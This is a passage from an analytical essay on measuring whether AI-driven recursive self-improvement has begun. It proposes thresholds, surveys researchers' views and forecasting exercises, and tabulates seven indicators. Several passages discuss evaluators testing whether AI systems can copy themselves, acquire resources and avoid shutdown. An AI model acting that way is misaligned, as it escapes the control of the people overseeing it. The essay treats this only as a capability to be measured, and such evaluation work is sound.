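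None of the 14 metrics has a threshold at which people should conclude that an explosion has begun. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish metrics on automated research, but neither has proposed thresholds that would trigger limits.

Chan and colleagues' September paper has the same gap. It proposes that companies report three kinds of information to governments and auditors. The first would show how likely an explosion is, for example whether shortages of computing power or data are holding research back. The second would show its onset, through the fraction of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. The third would show whether people still oversee the work, including who decides to widen the internal use of research systems and what incidents those systems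 have caused. But the paper leaves a precise definition of the onset to future work, so a government could receive all this information and still not know which results would show that an explosion had begun.

Without agreed definitions, people could read the same data in opposite ways. Besides the loose and strict senses of recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and Whitfill's note for METR lists a third that requires faster-than-exponential growth. Recursive self-improvement had begun years ago by the loosest definition, while Anthropic's own index stood at zero in August 2026 by the strictest.

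### A threshold of 15%

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does propose a number. Its test multiplies three elasticities, as explained earlier, and asks whether the product exceeds 1. The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. From the link between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it estimates that a 1% gain in the efficiency of algorithms adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%, and a full point must therefore raise it by

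1 / 0.065 ≈ 15%

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. By this test, the loop at Anthropic would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made the company's research 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. A year later, Anthropic's staff said it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09). At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

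Anthropic's later surveys don't pass the test either. Staff rated themselves twice as productive with the company's strongest internal model as with Claude Mythos 5, which they had used a few months earlier. That gain would reach 15% per point if it came within five points, but at its recent pace of about 29 points a year, Anthropic gains five points in only two months. The survey answers also probably exaggerate the gain.

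The weak point is the threshold, which depends on the return to research. If the return is 1.2, the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the requirement falls from 15% to about 13% per point. If it is 1.9, the highest, the requirement falls to about 8%, and Anthropic's 9% would already be enough. An average since February 2025 also hides any recent rise in the gain per point, which is probably increasing, according to the paper. The paper's estimate is therefore better evidence that the loop was too weak over those 16 points than that it was too weak in late 2026.

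Outsiders could get better evidence than survey answers if a company let them give a new model to randomly chosen teams while the others kept the old one. A cheaper option, which the paper suggests for a related question, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Tadepalli would start by measuring how fast AI becomes more efficient at research tasks it can already do, because that rate affects the results of his simulations more than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year, partly because companies have disclosed little about the computing power behind their models since 2024.

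### What would change researchers' minds?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a frontier AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. In 22 of the interviews, the researchers discussed what milestones they expected or what evidence would change their view.

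| Milestone | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability | 8 | A model writes 10,000 lines of code without an error |
| A single demonstration | 5 | AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided |
| Growth in research productivity | 3 | Companies no longer need researchers |
| Measured help to researchers | 3 | AI makes researchers ten times as productive |

Most of these are poor indicators by the standards above. Few have a date, and a single demonstration can come from one lucky run among hundreds. One researcher at a frontier company did suggest a milestone that others can check, a METR time horizon of 40 hours, which he thought was perhaps five doublings away. He assumed the horizon doubles every four months, which implies a date of about May 2027.

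By April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, the longest METR can measure reliably. Going from 16 to 40 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months at his rate, so models may have passed the milestone in 2026 without anyone being able to confirm it. A claim that sets a threshold therefore needs a test that can still measure models reliably when they reach it.

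The counts show what researchers think of first, but not how common each view is in the field. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people, and 14% agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Participants from frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles, so a different mix of participants would have produced different counts.

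Two findings make indicators harder to design. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more and more of the best research systems for their own use, in which case tests of released models would detect an acceleration late. A forecasting researcher in the group also warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people care about. An exact benchmark score is easy to check, but a company can reach it without getting any closer to an explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but two honest observers could disagree for years over whether it has happened. It is therefore sensible to use several exact indicators that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

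### Questions that both sides accept

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find good indicators systematically by building what it calls conditional trees. Its researchers choose a distant outcome, such as an AI catastrophe before 2100, and ask an expert which event in the next few years would most change her estimate of its probability. They then ask her to suppose that this event has happened and to name the next one that would matter most. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how likely the outcome would be with and without it.

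A question is more useful if one of its possible answers would change people's minds a lot and has a real chance of occurring. In the worked example above, the reader's probability moves by about 19 percentage points on average over the two possible results. If an event would raise that probability from 30% to 99% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the average movement is about 0.14 points. Dramatic warning signs, such as an AI system seizing a power grid, are often similarly persuasive but unlikely.

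In 2023 the institute also ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI looked together for evidence that could settle the matter. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 20% among the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other.

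They did find questions about the years up to 2030 that mattered to both sides. One of the best was whether independent evaluators such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the others less worried if it was no. But the participants' own figures implied that the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. The institute concluded that the disagreement had little to do with expectations for the years before 2030 and more to do with expectations about later decades and general views of how the world works.

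A claim about pace should be easier to settle than the project's questions about catastrophe, but a single result may still change little. In August 2025 METR published a small survey about effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If the acceleration happens, it will favour the experts by a Bayes factor of 2.5. If it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.15. Because both groups thought the acceleration unlikely, its absence would be weak evidence about which group understands AI better.

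### Seven indicators

The next table applies these standards to the four parts of a turning-point claim. A result between the two thresholds would leave the question open. "Proposed" means a named source suggested the threshold or supplied the forecast behind it. The illustrative thresholds are examples of what both sides might agree on.

| Part | Indicator | Latest value | Would support the claim | Would count against it | Date | Who measures it | Status of thresholds |
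|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Yearly gain in the best ECI score | 14 points a year, September 2024 to September 2026 | 26 points or more | 17 points or fewer | November 2027 | Epoch AI | Illustrative |
| Pace | Speed of progress inside Anthropic, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | 3 times or more | Under 1.3 times | October 2027 | METR, if Anthropic admits it again | Illustrative |
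| Feedback | Extra research productivity per ECI point | About 9%, from staff surveys | 15% or more | Under 8% | End of 2027 | Nobody yet; it needs an experiment inside a company | 15% proposed by *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the rest illustrative |
| Feedback | AI papers on unpublished research questions that expert graders would accept | 0 of 2 | 10 or more of 20 | 2 or fewer of 20 | Mid-2028 | University researchers | Date from an extrapolation in Chan and colleagues, the rest illustrative |
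| Transformation | Productivity gain that company executives attribute to AI | 9 in 10 report no effect over three years | 5% or more on average | 1.4% or less | Early 2029 | Economists who survey firms | 1.4% is the executives' own forecast, 5% illustrative |
| Transformation | Share of US firms that use AI | 22% in July 2026 | 50% or more | 38% or less | July 2028 | US Census Bureau | Illustrative |
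| Leverage (one premise only) | AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | No such finding by the inspectors of the Hugging Face attack | Independent evaluators find it | They test for it and do not find it | 2030 | METR or a similar body | Proposed in the Forecasting Research Institute's project |

Progress in the best ECI score would have to nearly double to reach the threshold of 26 points in a year. Claude Fable 5.2 had just lifted the record above its old trend in November 2026, so a year starting then is a demanding test for the claim's supporters. The 38% threshold for the share of firms using AI is about what an ordinary S-shaped curve through the 2025 and 2026 figures would give by July 2028. The productivity forecast comes from Yotzov and colleagues' survey of more than 5,000 executives, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites.

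The test with research papers extends the one Kirgis and colleagues ran. Two questions are too few to distinguish agents that succeed half the time from agents that succeed a tenth of the time, but 20 are enough. If the agents' true success rate were one half, they would get two or fewer acceptances only about once in 5,000 such tests. The graders should not know whether a person or a machine wrote each paper, and some papers should come from human researchers working under the same time limit.

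Both sides would do better to require two good readings on feedback in a row, at least six months apart, because progress can come in spurts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of the low-level code that runs on AI chips. If that code now runs at half the maximum possible speed, AI can double its speed only once. A company might pass the 15% threshold during such a spurt and fall back below it a year later.

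Accurate indicators can also point to different conclusions. If AI research accelerated while companies in transport or healthcare noticed little effect, the feedback rows would support the claim and the transformation rows would count against it. Anyone who had predicted a turning point would then have to say whether they meant feedback or transformation.

The earliest deadlines will pass before most of these results arrive. Amodei's botnet warning and Hinton's one-year deadline for lawmakers both expire around September 2027, and no row in the table measures whether lawmakers have run out of time.

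### When companies slow down on purpose

All these tests assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can, and in 2026 some stopped doing so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, after another incident, OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models and later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters had expected in October.

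Pauses in training can hide an acceleration. Suppose the underlying pace has doubled from 14 ECI points a year to 28, but the leading companies stop training for three months of the year. The record then rises by 21 points, which falls between the thresholds. If they stop for six months, it rises by 14 points, the same as it would have without any acceleration, and this result would count against a true claim in the table. A company can also make progress appear to accelerate by holding back a model and releasing it together with its successor, which produces a sudden jump even if its research never sped up.

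In the worked example, the indicator had a 50% chance of appearing if the claim was true and a 5% chance if it was false. Suppose that long pauses cut these chances to 20% and 2%. If nothing appears by the deadline, the reader should then lower her probability from 30% to 26%, rather than to 18% as she would without the pauses.

This reasoning gives believers an easy excuse, because in any year some company will have delayed something. They can avoid suspicion by agreeing in advance which delays count. For example, both sides could agree to extend each deadline only by the length of any pause that a company announced at the start and outsiders confirmed. Under that rule, OpenAI's two-week pause in August would extend the deadline by two weeks. At the old pace, that is about half a point on the ECI, which would not explain a shortfall of ten points.

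Inspections inside companies are less affected by the problem. An inspector with access to the records can compare what researchers achieved per month of active work and test models the company never released. The measure of research productivity per ECI point doesn't depend on the calendar at all, since it compares one model with the next.

Other obstacles could slow progress in the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an article in The Economist reporting that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Legal speed limits like those Amodei proposes would have a larger effect. If a government adopted them and no explosion followed, observers could not tell from the public record alone whether the limits had prevented one.

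### Why nobody can test leverage soon

Indicators of pace, feedback and transformation measure things that happen, but to measure leverage, people would have to compare two courses of events when they can observe only one. If Congress passes a strict law in 2027 and nothing terrible follows, the law may have prevented a disaster, there may have been no danger, or a law passed in 2032 might have worked just as well.

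Waiting would settle a forecast of growth, but it doesn't settle a claim about leverage. Suppose historians in 2040 agree that AI research became fully automatic in 2029. They will know a lot about the pace and the feedback, but to judge leverage they will still have to estimate what people could have changed in 2026 and in 2029. Historians still argue about whether different decisions in July 1914 would have prevented the First World War or only postponed it.

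The premises behind leverage are easier to test. Amodei's case depends on people losing, within a few years, the ability to correct their mistakes. If independent evaluators found in 2028 that AI systems could copy themselves and resist shutdown, that would support his case, because later governments would have fewer options than today's. If evaluators searched thoroughly until 2030 and found no such abilities, and the feedback indicators had also failed, he would have lost his main reason for thinking that 2026 mattered more than 2031.

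Even then, someone could argue on other grounds that present choices matter a great deal. Laws, technical standards and company habits may be easier to shape while they are new, whether or not AI ever improves itself. Researchers could study this by comparing early rules for aviation or nuclear power with later attempts to change them. Such a study would show how often early decisions last, but not that decisions about AI made in 2026 will outlast those made in 2031 or turn out to be the ones that matter.
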